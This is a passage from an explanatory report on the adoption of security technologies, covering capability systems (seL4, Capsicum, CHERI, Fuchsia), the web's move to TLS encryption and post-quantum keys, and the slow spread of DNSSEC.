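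seL4 is easier to adopt in cars and military radios because one company chooses all the software on the device and can get the full benefit without waiting for anyone else. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system built on seL4, puts more of the blame for limited adoption on researchers. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), he lists a history of overpromising, tools that are painful to use, and a habit of staying in the laboratory instead of supporting customers.

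### Capsicum, capabilities inside Unix

In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues added capabilities to FreeBSD, a descendant of Unix, although Hardy had advised against adding them to an existing system. Unix already had something similar. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a number the program uses to refer to the open file. A program cannot forge a descriptor, but it can pass one to another program. But descriptors carry broad rights. Even a read-only one lets its holder try to change the file's permissions.

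A program that uses Capsicum starts normally and opens what it needs, such as an input file and a network connection. It can then wrap each descriptor in a capability that allows only some of about 60 kinds of operation, for example reading but not writing. It can weaken a capability but never strengthen it. The program then makes a single system call to enter capability mode, which it cannot leave. From then on, the program and any process it starts cannot use global names, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. An attacker who then takes over the program can use only the descriptors the program has kept or later receives.

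A program that holds a descriptor for a directory can still open files inside it. With a descriptor for the system's library directory, it can open a library there, but it cannot use a path that leads out of the directory to the password file. The kernel rejects any path that contains "..", which refers to the parent directory, even when the path is harmless. If the kernel allowed the harmless ones, two cooperating programs could move directories during the check and escape.

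This design partly addresses Hardy's objection. Ambient authority remains in the system, but a process in capability mode has none, so the two kinds of authority do not mix inside that process.

The team tried Capsicum on several programs. One was tcpdump, which displays network traffic and had a history of security holes in the code that interprets packets. The team added about ten lines, two to put tcpdump into capability mode just before that code runs and the rest to stop it from reading the user's keystrokes. Even this small change broke domain name lookups, because the lookup code didn't open its settings file until tcpdump was already in capability mode. The team fixed this by moving lookups to a separate service.

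The compression tool gzip needed 409 new lines of code because the team had to divide it into two processes. The new version seemed faster than the original until the team found that the user's chosen compression level was not reaching the second process.

Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, already used several kinds of sandbox, or restricted environment, so Capsicum can be compared with them. The Windows sandbox took 22,350 lines of code, mostly to forward requests that the sandboxed processes could no longer make themselves, and it still let those processes reach the network and files on some USB sticks. The Mac sandbox took 560 lines, and three Linux sandboxes took 200, 605 and 11,301. The Capsicum sandbox took about 100. That count slightly understates the work required, because Chromium's developers had already split the browser into separate processes and written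 the code that passes files and messages between them. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their small change depended on this.

### The Linux port and pledge

Once an operating system supports Capsicum, each application developer can adopt it independently and benefit immediately. FreeBSD included it in 2012 and turned it on by default two years later. David Drysdale, an engineer at Google, proposed a Linux port to the kernel's maintainers in 2014, but they never merged it. Linux already had seccomp, a filter on the requests that a program can make to the kernel. Developers therefore had to write a different sandbox to protect most of their users, and supporting Capsicum was extra work for the few on FreeBSD. In 2020 Linux did add one feature that grew out of Drysdale's work, a way to confine file lookups to one folder.

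OpenBSD, a Unix system whose developers emphasise security, chose a simpler mechanism called pledge. When its developers presented pledge in 2015, they objected that only 12 programs used Capsicum. With pledge, a program lists the kinds of operation it will still need, such as reading files or using the network, and the kernel kills it if it attempts anything else. Many programs need only a line or two of added code. OpenBSD's developers maintain both the kernel and the system's standard programs, and they converted most of those programs within about a year.

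The simplicity of pledge makes it less precise. A program that keeps the right to read files can normally read every file its user can, so it can still become a confused deputy. In 2018, OpenBSD added a second mechanism that limits which paths a program can see.

The count of 12 programs came from the promoters of a rival, five years after the Capsicum paper, and FreeBSD's developers later converted more. Twelve is still few for a mechanism that took ten lines in the best case. Those lines were easy to write, but somebody first had to work out everything a program opens and when, which was often hard.

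### Phones, file pickers and Fuchsia

Most people first used something like a capability system on a phone. The iPhone and Android both use kernels from the Unix family, but when they opened to outside developers in 2008, there were few existing apps that new restrictions could break, so Apple and Google could require each app to run in its own sandbox, without access to other apps' private files. Developers accepted this because they had no other practical way to reach those users.

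A sandboxed app can open the user's documents through a file picker. When the app requests one, system software outside the sandbox displays the user's files. When the user taps a document, the system gives the app access to that document only. The tap both identifies the file and authorises its use, as a capability would have done for Tymshare's compiler, so the user does not have to answer a separate permission question.

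Apple later brought the same arrangement to the Mac and has required it for software in its Mac App Store since 2012. But the Mac had decades of existing programs, so people can still install unsandboxed ones from elsewhere. Phones are not pure capability systems either, because an app can ask for access to all of a user's contacts or photos and keep it even when its current task doesn't need it.

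With Fuchsia, Google replaced the kernel too. Its kernel, Zircon, gives programs handles, which are capabilities with specific rights, and a new program starts with only the handles another program passes to it. In 2021 Google began to replace the Linux-based software on its Nest Hub smart displays with Fuchsia through an ordinary update that kept the same interface and features. Google made the hardware and controlled the software, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to change.

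Phones and laptops are harder because their users expect existing apps to work. Google's engineers have built a layer that runs Linux programs on Fuchsia, but Google cut jobs on the Fuchsia team in 2023, and the system has not replaced Android or ChromeOS. Fuchsia's kernel, Zircon, may also be slower than seL4. In measurements from 2019 that Heiser cites, a message and its reply between two programs took 8,157 processor cycles on Zircon and 986 on seL4.

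### CHERI, capabilities in the processor

CHERI puts capabilities into the processor. The University of Cambridge and SRI International, a US research institute, began the project in 2010, and Robert Watson of the Capsicum team is one of its leaders. CHERI addresses a weakness of C and C++, the languages of much existing system software. In these languages, a pointer is usually just a number giving a memory location, so a faulty program can run past the end of a list and read or overwrite the memory beyond it. Attackers exploit such faults.

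A CHERI pointer is a capability for one region of memory. It is twice as long as an ordinary pointer because it also records where the region begins and ends and what the program may do there. The processor checks these limits on every access and marks the pointer as invalid if software tampers with it. Basic CHERI does not stop a program from using memory it has already released, but CHERIoT, a variant for small devices, does.

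Because the compiler creates these pointers, programmers can protect most C code by recompiling it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* introduced a 2021 pilot study led by Watson and Ben Laurie, another of Capsicum's designers. Their team adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing only about 0.026% of them.

CHERI's potential benefit is large, though smaller than some summaries suggest. UKRI's *Final Impact Evaluation Report* (2025), an assessment of the UK's CHERI programme for the national research funder, attributes about 70% of reported vulnerabilities to memory faults. It states that CHERI can mitigate 70% of those, or about half of all reported vulnerabilities.

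The UK government put £70 million into that programme, Digital Security by Design, from 2019. It expected £117 million from industry, but private co-investment had passed £238 million by July 2025, more than half of it from 13 sources, mostly large companies such as Google and Microsoft. The money helped pay for Morello, an experimental board with a CHERI processor from Arm, whose processor designs are used in nearly all smartphones. Yet no product with CHERI was on the market when the evaluation appeared.

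The original plan was for Arm to add CHERI to its standard designs, from which it would spread to phones. UKRI now considers this unlikely in the medium term, because nobody will pay to update so much software until a major supplier of phones or software demands it. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's technology ministry, reports that chip makers won't produce the hardware until software exists for it, and developers won't write that software until the chips are on sale. Customers rarely ask for either, because most don't know about the risk. CHERI would also take up space on a phone chip that could be used for features buyers notice.

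In the adoption model, easy recompilation lowers the software developer's cost, c, but the benefit of adopting alone, s, stays at zero until someone sells a suitable chip. The chip maker has to pay for a new design before it can sell to anyone. Compatible software cannot start adoption when another layer, here the chip, has to change first. QUIC avoided this problem because it could run over existing equipment.

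Porting software has been harder than the pilot's 0.026% suggests. UKRI's summary of the programme's results (2025) claimed that developers could use CHERI without extensively rewriting code. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) analysed reports from 15 teams that spent up to 12 months moving defence-related software to Morello, including drone libraries, a smart camera and an operating system kernel. Some code needed only trivial changes, and some improved in quality during porting, but progress was slow and many teams reduced the scope of their projects.

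Faily found six kinds of obstacle: dependencies on other people's software, scarce knowledge, missing tools, slower performance, an unstable platform and old code that needed repair. One team could not install a Python package because nobody had adapted the libraries it relied on. Another needed help from an open-source community that was busy overhauling its own product. A program can therefore be easy to move even when the software around it is not ready. The study provides little evidence about security because the teams mostly tested whether their software still worked.

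The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) reports that software was ahead of hardware by early 2026. Most organisations still depended on reprogrammable chips, prototypes, development boards or early designs for small devices, and most use was in evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The alliance promotes CHERI, so it had little reason to understate progress. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) presents interim findings from the same government-funded work and puts silicon first among the blockers, including the lack of chips that can run Linux. In the talk *CHERI*, Whitehouse (2026), technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, also listed incentives and the cost of parts.

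Capability hardware is arriving first in small chips for embedded devices, such as industrial controllers. DSIT had expected this, because these chips are cheaper to design and a new product may have no old software to update. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced that the British company SCI Semiconductor had received its first CHERIoT chips from the factory. By September the company had raised another £5 million and had orders worth more than £2 million, according to Today's Startup News' *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M* (2026). Its government contracts came to £7.7 million, so public money still provided much of its funding.

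CHERI also competes with cheaper ways to fix memory faults. In *Memory Safety at Scale*, Rebert (2026) points to software checks and AI systems that translate old code into safer languages. Rebert expects that if AI progress levels off and mass rewriting remains out of reach, CHERI will be useful for protecting old code that a company does not own and cannot change. AI progress has not levelled off so far, and if translation worked at scale, it would replace much of the old code that CHERI is meant to protect.

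## TLS and the move of the web to encryption

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic, needed only new software in browsers and web servers, whereas CHERI needs new chips. Netscape released the first public version in 1995, under the name SSL, mainly so that shops could take card numbers online. People now load nearly all web pages over HTTPS, the web's transfer protocol run over TLS.

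### What happens in a connection

When a user opens an "https" address, the browser makes an ordinary connection to the server and lists the TLS versions and ciphers it supports. The server picks a version and a cipher from the list, sends a certificate for its public key, and signs part of the exchange to prove that it holds the matching secret key.

The browser then has to check the site's certificate, which comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that confirms who controls a name. To do this, the browser follows a chain of signatures from the site's certificate to an intermediate certificate that the CA holds, and from there to a root certificate that ships with the browser (Hurst, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, 2026).

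The two sides also agree on an encryption key. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each can compute the same key from its own secret and the other's value, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two values cannot.

Routers forward encrypted packets like any others, so network operators did not have to do anything. The browser and the site both needed TLS, which could have made early adoption nearly worthless. But a few companies made almost all browsers, and they included TLS long before most sites wanted it. A site that turned on encryption could then protect nearly all its visitors immediately, regardless of what other sites did.

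### Free certificates, rewards and warnings

Even so, most sites stayed unencrypted for twenty years. A certificate often cost tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and an administrator had to order, install and renew it by hand. Each encrypted site also generally needed its own IPv4 address, until browsers began to name the requested site at the start of the exchange. Many shops and banks encrypted their login and payment pages and left the rest open. In 2015 HTTPS accounted for only about 30 to 45% of page loads in Chrome, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

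Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that opened to the public in December 2015, removed most of this cost. It issues free certificates through ACME, a protocol that automates the administrator's work. The site's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random token. The software puts the token at a set address on the site, and Let's Encrypt fetches it to confirm that the applicant controls the site. The first certificates lasted 90 days, and the software renewed them automatically.

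Let's Encrypt had issued one million certificates by March 2016. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, and by late 2025 often ten million a day, according to figures that Willison (2025) quotes. In January 2026, 60.7% of all websites used it, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let’s Encrypt for websites* (2026).

The share of browsing in Chrome that used HTTPS reached 95 to 99% around 2020. In *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025), the head of Let's Encrypt's parent organisation says Let's Encrypt played a leading role but cannot claim all the credit. In 2014 Google began to rank encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results. Browser makers supported HTTP/2, which can load pages faster, only on encrypted connections, and stopped unencrypted pages from asking for a user's location. From July 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page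 "Not secure". All this happened within a few years, so it is hard to separate the effect of Let's Encrypt's free certificates from the effect of the changes made by Google and other browser makers.

Encrypted sites were still vulnerable when a user typed a bare name such as "example.com", because the browser usually requested the unencrypted version first and the site then redirected it to HTTPS. An attacker on the same wireless network could intercept that first request and keep the user on an unencrypted copy of the site. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS), which the IETF standardised in 2012, lets a site require browsers to use only encrypted connections to it for a set period, often a year. It also stops users from clicking past a certificate warning.

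HSTS does not protect a first visit, because the browser has not yet received the instruction. Browser makers therefore ship a list of sites that have asked for HSTS to apply from the first visit. The browser can then treat an unencrypted connection to a listed site as an attack. The list is much like the public record of adopters that Ozment and Schechter proposed for signed email.

### Browser defaults in 2025 and 2026

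The share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS hardly rose after 2020. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic goes to sites at private addresses, such as a home router's settings page. Because different networks reuse these addresses, a CA cannot establish who owns one. Excluding private sites, HTTPS accounted for nearly 97% of Chrome's page loads on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac in 2025. Thompson and colleagues still considered the remaining unencrypted loads dangerous, because an attacker needs only one to send a user to a malicious page.

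Firefox now tries HTTPS first for all users and falls back to HTTP without a warning if that fails. Mozilla's security engineers estimated from early data on their blog, attackanddefense.dev (2025), that this raised HTTPS requests by at least 1.5%. The fallback avoids new error pages, but an attacker can trigger it by blocking the HTTPS attempt.

Chrome now asks all users for permission by default before it makes an unencrypted connection, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (2026). Users often missed the old "Not secure" label, which appeared only after the connection had exposed their data. The new warning covers only public sites, and Chrome does not repeat it for sites the user visits regularly. In a trial that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

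*HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that 98.60% of human requests were encrypted. Estimates vary depending on what they count. The Firefox figure that Willison quotes was only about 80% in late 2025, well below Chrome's.

### Old versions and downgrade attacks

Old versions of SSL and TLS stayed in use after they were no longer secure. SSL 3.0 was released in 1996, TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. A browser that dropped an old version could no longer reach servers that supported nothing newer, and users would probably have blamed the browser. In 2014 the major browsers still accepted SSL 3.0, then 18 years old.

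TLS has a defence against downgrade attacks. At the end of the opening exchange, or handshake, each side sends a cryptographic summary of the messages it has seen. If an attacker has altered the list of versions, the summaries do not match. But some servers failed when a browser offered a version they did not know, so browsers retried failed connections with an older version. This let an attacker force a downgrade by blocking the first attempts.

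In October 2014, Google researchers published POODLE, an attack that forced a browser to fall back to SSL 3.0. It then used a flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads messages to recover a user's login cookie one byte at a time. In 2015, FREAK and Logjam exploited the weak keys that US export rules had required in the 1990s. The US had relaxed those rules by 2000, but many servers still accepted the keys.

Updating the browser did not always protect users. The DROWN attack, published in 2016, used a server's support for SSL 2.0 to decrypt users' traffic sent to it over newer versions of the protocol, if the server used the same key for both. In 2018 Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla jointly announced that they would drop TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in 2020. As in the joint IPv6 launch, acting together made each company less likely to lose users to a competitor.

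### Trust in every certificate authority

Another weakness of the original design was that a browser would accept a certificate for almost any site from any CA it trusted. Every site's security therefore depended on the least careful CA. In the summer of 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates, including one that covered Google's sites. Someone used it to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, mostly in Iran. Google was not a DigiNotar customer and had no way to stop DigiNotar from issuing the certificate.

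DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not tell the public. The fraud became public in August because Chrome contained a list of the keys that Google's own sites should use, and a user in Iran reported the warning Chrome showed when a key did not match. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government had to replace the DigiNotar certificates on its official websites in a hurry.

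A built-in list of keys cannot cover the whole web. Adam Langley and Ben Laurie at Google proposed a broader remedy called Certificate Transparency. Before a CA issues a certificate, it submits the details to public logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, which the CA puts inside the certificate, and browsers reject certificates that lack receipts. Anyone can check that a log's operator has not removed or altered an entry, and site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Certificate Transparency does not prevent a CA from issuing a fraudulent certificate, and it exposes one only if someone checks the logs.

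Website operators did not have to change anything, because the receipts came with the certificate and older browsers ignored them. CAs had to do the work, even though the logs would expose their mistakes. Google could require them to log certificates because few customers would buy one that Chrome rejected. It began in 2015 with the most expensive type of certificate. That year, Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that Symantec, one of the largest CAs, had issued without permission, and it then required Symantec to log all its certificates. Browser makers eventually stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates. Google extended the logging requirement to all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed that October and Firefox in 2025.

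A stolen CA key is still a threat. In October 2026 a researcher proved that someone had compromised the secret keys of eight intermediate certificates at eMudhra, an Indian CA. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), anyone with one of these keys could impersonate any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day the researcher reported the problem, and Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. Chrome's users did not need to restart their browser, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). But much other software does not download lists of blocked certificates, so it remained exposed until developers released an update and users installed it.

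### TLS 1.3 in the shape of TLS 1.2

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, is a thorough redesign. Its designers removed an older method of agreeing on keys that let anyone who stole a server's secret key decrypt traffic recorded years earlier. They also removed weak ciphers, compression and several other features that attackers had exploited. The new version encrypts the server's certificate, and on a first connection the browser can normally send a request after one round trip, compared with two in TLS 1.2.

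Early trials of TLS 1.3 broke connections even when both the browser and the server supported it. Many companies and schools run firewalls or filters that inspect the unencrypted start of each connection, and some of this equipment blocked messages it did not recognise. In early 2017, a Chrome update that enabled a draft of TLS 1.3 disrupted thousands of school laptops in Maryland because of a web filter. TLS was supposed to need changes only at the two ends of a connection, but after twenty years the equipment in between depended on its details.

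The designers responded by making TLS 1.3 look like TLS 1.2. The browser's first message gives its version as 1.2 and lists the versions it actually supports in an extension, which older servers should ignore. The server's reply has the same layout as in TLS 1.2, and both sides can send a message left over from TLS 1.2 that no longer does anything. To a filter, the exchange looks like two machines resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session.

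They also improved protection against downgrades. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates an older version, it places a fixed marker in a field that otherwise contains random data. A browser that offered TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it finds the marker, because the marker means that someone has interfered.

The old version field had become unusable because developers had seldom tested how their software handled unfamiliar numbers in it. Similar neglect spoiled IPv6's extension options, which Thaler blames on commercial pressure to save money or improve speed. David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, devised a remedy called GREASE. The IETF reserved a group of meaningless values, and Chrome puts randomly chosen ones in its lists of ciphers, extensions and versions. Correctly written servers ignore these values, but a faulty server fails as soon as its developers test it with Chrome, so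 they are likely to fix it before release. The IETF published GREASE as RFC 8701 in 2020.

### Post-quantum key exchange

A large enough quantum computer could break the key exchange that TLS has long used, and eavesdroppers can record traffic now to decrypt it later. Browsers and servers have therefore begun to use a hybrid exchange, which combines the older method with ML-KEM, a newer one that should resist quantum computers. An attacker has to break both methods to recover the key.

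The change revealed another fault in existing equipment. When Chrome turned on an early version of it for desktop users in 2024, the new keys made the browser's first message too long for a single packet. Some servers and filters had always received that message in one packet and could not handle two packets. GREASE had tested them with unfamiliar values but not with unusual lengths.

Adoption was still fast. Firefox supported the current hybrid method from October 2024, Chrome and Edge from November 2024, and Safari from September 2025, according to *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, had turned on post-quantum encryption for all of them in 2022. By the end of October 2025, the method protected most human traffic to Cloudflare, according to Westerbaan's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*. In April 2026 Cloudflare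 (2026) put the share at over 65%, and by December it had reached 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

Firefox's share was 52% of secure connections in December, according to TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026). This is probably lower than Cloudflare's figure because Firefox users connect to all kinds of servers, while Cloudflare counts only traffic to its own network, which already supports the method.

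Where TLS 1.3 is in place, the switch can take very little work. The password manager 1Password needed one policy change on its servers and one updated software component in its apps (Martin, 2026, *How we deployed post-quantum TLS without any code changes*). But some administrators have set their own list of permitted methods, perhaps years ago as a security measure, and that list can keep the new method switched off.

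Certificates have been slower to change. No publicly trusted CA issues post-quantum certificates yet, according to *Mozilla Is Fast-Tracking Post-Quantum Encryption in Firefox to Keep You Protected* (Rudra, 2026). Signature size is a problem because each connection carries several signatures, and a common post-quantum type takes up about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve type widely used today.

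Merkle Tree Certificates, which browser makers plan to adopt, would reduce this burden. A CA adds certificates to a public log and signs many of them at once, and each site sends a short proof that its certificate is in the log. This makes logging part of issuing a certificate, whereas Certificate Transparency added it as a separate step. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its target for full post-quantum security from 2029 to 2027. Zorz reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (2026) that Cloudflare plans to issue the new certificates itself, but that its CA first had to apply to four root programmes, which decide which CAs browsers and operating systems trust.

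### How browser makers enforce change

Encryption on the web was optional at first, then became cheap, and only then became nearly compulsory. Browser makers could not easily have changed that order. DeBlasio and colleagues explain that when much of the web was unencrypted, the "Not secure" label was the strongest warning that would not spoil the browser for its users. In the adoption model, an individual site did not have to wait for others to adopt encryption, because it benefited even if they didn't. Browser makers, however, could block or warn about old practices only after most sites had abandoned them.

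A deadline that Google set in December 2026 shows how fast they can now move. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would reject certificates from any CA whose own key uses P-256, a common elliptic curve. Hurst estimated from Certificate Transparency logs that this affects about 23% of unexpired certificates. Nearly all of them will expire before the deadline, and most sites should get a replacement at a routine renewal. Google's own CA issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates, so Google will do much of the replacement work.

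Google gave no technical reason for singling out P-256. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had just warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, Martin (2026) notes that Google may simply be following the NSA, whose older standard never allowed P-256. CAs have to meet the deadline either way.

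US phone carriers, which sign caller ID information to prevent spoofing, depend on the same curve but cannot replace it as easily. Hurst found it in 16 of the system's 19 root certificates (*Where else does P-256 live?*, 2026). Caller ID has a governing body and a federal regulator, much as the web has root programmes. But P-256 is the only method the standard requires carriers to support for signing calls, so every carrier has to upgrade its equipment before the system can rely on another.

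Browser makers have less influence over other software. *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* found that 87.80% of requests from bots were encrypted, about 11 percentage points below the human share. One likely reason is that bots do not receive browser warnings. An AI agent that visits websites through its own software also lacks these protections unless its developers build them in.

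## DNSSEC and routing security

Before a browser can set up a TLS connection, it has to find the site's address, and its packets have to reach that address. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into addresses, and networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. Engineers designed both in the 1980s with no way to check that the information they carried was true. They later added DNSSEC to protect names, and RPKI and BGPsec to protect routes, but nobody has the kind of power over these systems that browser makers have over websites.

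### How a resolver checks a signed name

To look up a domain name, a laptop sends a query to a resolver, a server run by its internet provider or a company such as Google. For www.example.org, the resolver queries the root servers, which refer it to the .org servers, which refer it to the example.org servers. An attacker who can forge any of these replies can send the user to the wrong machine.

With DNSSEC, each level, or zone, signs its records. A zone usually has two keys. The zone signing key signs the ordinary records, and the key signing key signs the list of the zone's keys. The parent zone publishes a DS (Delegation Signer) record, which contains a fingerprint of the child's key signing key. The resolver can then work down from the root:

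1. It starts with the root's key signing key, which its operator or software supplier has installed in advance, and uses it to check the root's list of keys.
2. It uses a key from that list to check the root's DS record for .org, and confirms that .org's key signing key matches the fingerprint.
3. It does the same one level down, with .org's DS record for example.org.
4. It uses example.org's zone signing key to check the signature on the address itself.

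If a check fails, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. If example.org has no DS record, a signed reply from .org proves it, and the resolver accepts an unsigned answer. An attacker therefore cannot remove the signatures from a signed domain and pass it off as unsigned. The DS record serves as the public record of adopters that Ozment and Schechter wanted for signed email, so a signed name stays protected even if most other names are unsigned. But most laptops and phones do not check signatures themselves, so an attacker between the device and its resolver can still change the answer.

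Five parties have to act before any of this protects a lookup:

- The domain owner decides to use DNSSEC.
- The DNS operator, which runs the servers that hold the domain's records, creates the keys, signs the records and replaces the keys from time to time.
- The registrar, which sold the domain, passes the key's details to the registry.
- The registry, which runs the parent zone, publishes the DS record and signs it.
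- The resolver's operator turns on checking, which is called validation.

One company often fills several of these roles, which makes coordination easier. When different organisations fill them, any one of them can leave the chain incomplete. Pakistan's registry recently signed .pk, but CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that a scan in October 2026 found only one fully validating domain among 158,561. Another 1,230 had signed their records but had no DS record in the parent zone, so the signatures gave users no protection. In Ghana, by contrast, CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99% of the users measured can validate, but .gh itself is unsigned.

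### How many lookups DNSSEC protects

APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) reports that in 2025, validation reached 36% of users, meaning their resolvers reject badly signed names, and secure delegation reached 7% of domains, meaning they have a DS record in the parent zone. APNIC measures validation by putting a small test in online adverts. If users and domains were matched at random, DNSSEC would protect 0.36 × 0.07, or about 2.5%, of lookups. This is the x² rule with different shares for users and domains.

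The real figure is probably less than half of that. In *Measuring the Use of DNSSEC*, Huston (2023) used data from Cloudflare's public resolver to see which names people look up, and found that just under 3% of queries were for signed names. About 30% of users had a validating resolver at the time, so he estimated that DNSSEC protected about 1% of all queries. Huston's *Some DNSSEC Measurements* found that the share of queries for signed names was still 3% in 2025. With validation at 36%, the same calculation gives about 1.1%.

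The measured share is lower because the busiest domains are mostly unsigned. Huston found that Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Akamai did not sign the names behind their main services. This concentration of traffic makes DNSSEC less protective than the number of adopters suggests, though concentration can have the reverse effect when the busiest domains adopt early.

Validation is also concentrated. In 2023 about half of it came from the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare, which serve many users whose own provider does not validate. Huston's 2025 figures show some providers still turning validation on and others turning it off. The rate was 95% at the US provider Comcast and 90% in Mongolia, but had fallen to 9% in Romania and 10% in Portugal.

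### Why most owners do not sign

A mistake with DNSSEC can make a domain unreachable from much of the internet. Slack, the workplace messaging company, tried to turn on DNSSEC in September 2021. When some users could no longer reach the service, its engineers removed the DS record and stopped signing. But resolvers could keep copies of the DS record for up to 24 hours, and those with a copy still required signatures, so they rejected Slack's unsigned answers. According to Slack, the outage affected under 1% of its users and lasted about a day.

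The benefit is much harder to see, because the owner usually never hears about a forged answer that DNSSEC stops. TLS also prevents many of the same attacks, since an attacker who sends a user to the wrong machine still needs a valid certificate for the site. Huston therefore finds it hard to say what DNSSEC adds for popular sites, and infers that their operators fear an outage more than an attack.

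In the adoption model, the cost of DNSSEC includes a small chance of a large loss. Suppose a day offline would cost a company $1 million, and DNSSEC adds a 1% chance of such an outage each year. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, on top of what the company pays to manage its keys. These figures are invented, but they show why a company might decline to adopt DNSSEC even if the software were free.

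DNSSEC keys need continuing maintenance. In CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story*, Ramil Mastiyev explains that an operator can replace a zone signing key without outside coordination, but a new key signing key needs a new DS record, so the timing depends on the registrar, the registry and how long resolvers cache old records. He found DNSSEC on 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. He attributes the differences more to whether someone in the organisation is responsible for maintaining DNSSEC than to technical skill. His 905 domains were not a random sample, so the exact percentages matter less than the low adoption among companies with many skilled engineers.

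ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, requires accredited registrars (the companies that sell domains) to offer DNSSEC. But only 9.46% of 698 registrars had enabled it on their own domain, according to CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It*.

### Discounts in the Netherlands and automation elsewhere

By early 2023, about 60% of .nl domains had DNSSEC, compared with 4.3% of .com domains. Sweden, Norway and the Czech Republic had also passed 50%. SIDN, the registry for .nl, had given registrars a discount for signed domains. Many registrars also run their customers' DNS, so one company could sign thousands of domains by default, install the DS records and collect the discount on each of them without the owners having to do anything.

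This shows that DNSSEC can spread when the party that does the work gets paid. But its spread in .nl has done little for the average internet user. In Huston's 2023 data, .nl accounted for 0.4% of queries at Cloudflare's resolver and .com for 46%.

Several national registries have also automated the step that causes the most trouble, the DS update. The DNS operator publishes the details of the new key in the domain's zone, in records called CDS and CDNSKEY, and signs them with the current key. The registry reads the records, checks the signature and replaces the DS record. A domain that has no DS record yet has no trusted key to sign with, so the DNS operator can instead publish the request under one of its own names that already has DNSSEC. Registries in Switzerland, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Costa Rica and South Africa, among others, run some version of this automation. APNIC compares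 the idea to Let's Encrypt, which removed similar manual work from certificates.

Registries that automated DS updates made different choices about checks, locks and error messages. In July 2026 the IETF published common guidance as RFC 10026, *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, by Sheng and Thomassen. It requires whoever makes the update to confirm that all of the domain's servers give the same instructions and that validation will still work afterwards. If either check fails, the update must not go ahead. Registries and registrars must also accept manual updates, because an operator that has lost its signing key cannot sign a request for a new one.

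To limit outages like Slack's, the guidance also recommends that after each change, the registry should tell resolvers to keep the DS record for only 5 to 15 minutes, and return to the normal period some days later. Fifteen minutes is 1/96 of 24 hours, so in the invented example above, the expected loss would drop from $10,000 a year to about $100 if the loss grew in proportion to the time offline and the company noticed its mistake immediately.

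Registries for .com, .org and other generic domains cannot use this automation without ICANN's approval, which they were still waiting for in August 2026. The .com zone alone has 159.4 million domains, 42% of the world's total. Meanwhile, the number of DS records is growing slowly. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop*, reported 795,410 more in February 2026 than in the previous October. That is growth of about 3% in almost five months, if 7% of the world's roughly 380 million domains have a DS record.

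Automating DS record updates may soon matter for security as well as convenience. P-256, the elliptic curve that Chrome will stop accepting in CA keys, is also one of the most common choices for DNSSEC signatures. A domain that moves to another algorithm needs a new DS record, which under .com someone still has to arrange through the registrar.

### Certificate authorities must now check

TLS protects against many of the same attacks as DNSSEC, but it also depends on DNS. A certificate authority (CA) normally has to look up a domain in DNS before it can fetch the token that shows the applicant controls the domain. An attacker who can forge the response to that lookup can therefore obtain a valid certificate for someone else's site, and browsers will accept it even if the site itself has no security flaws.

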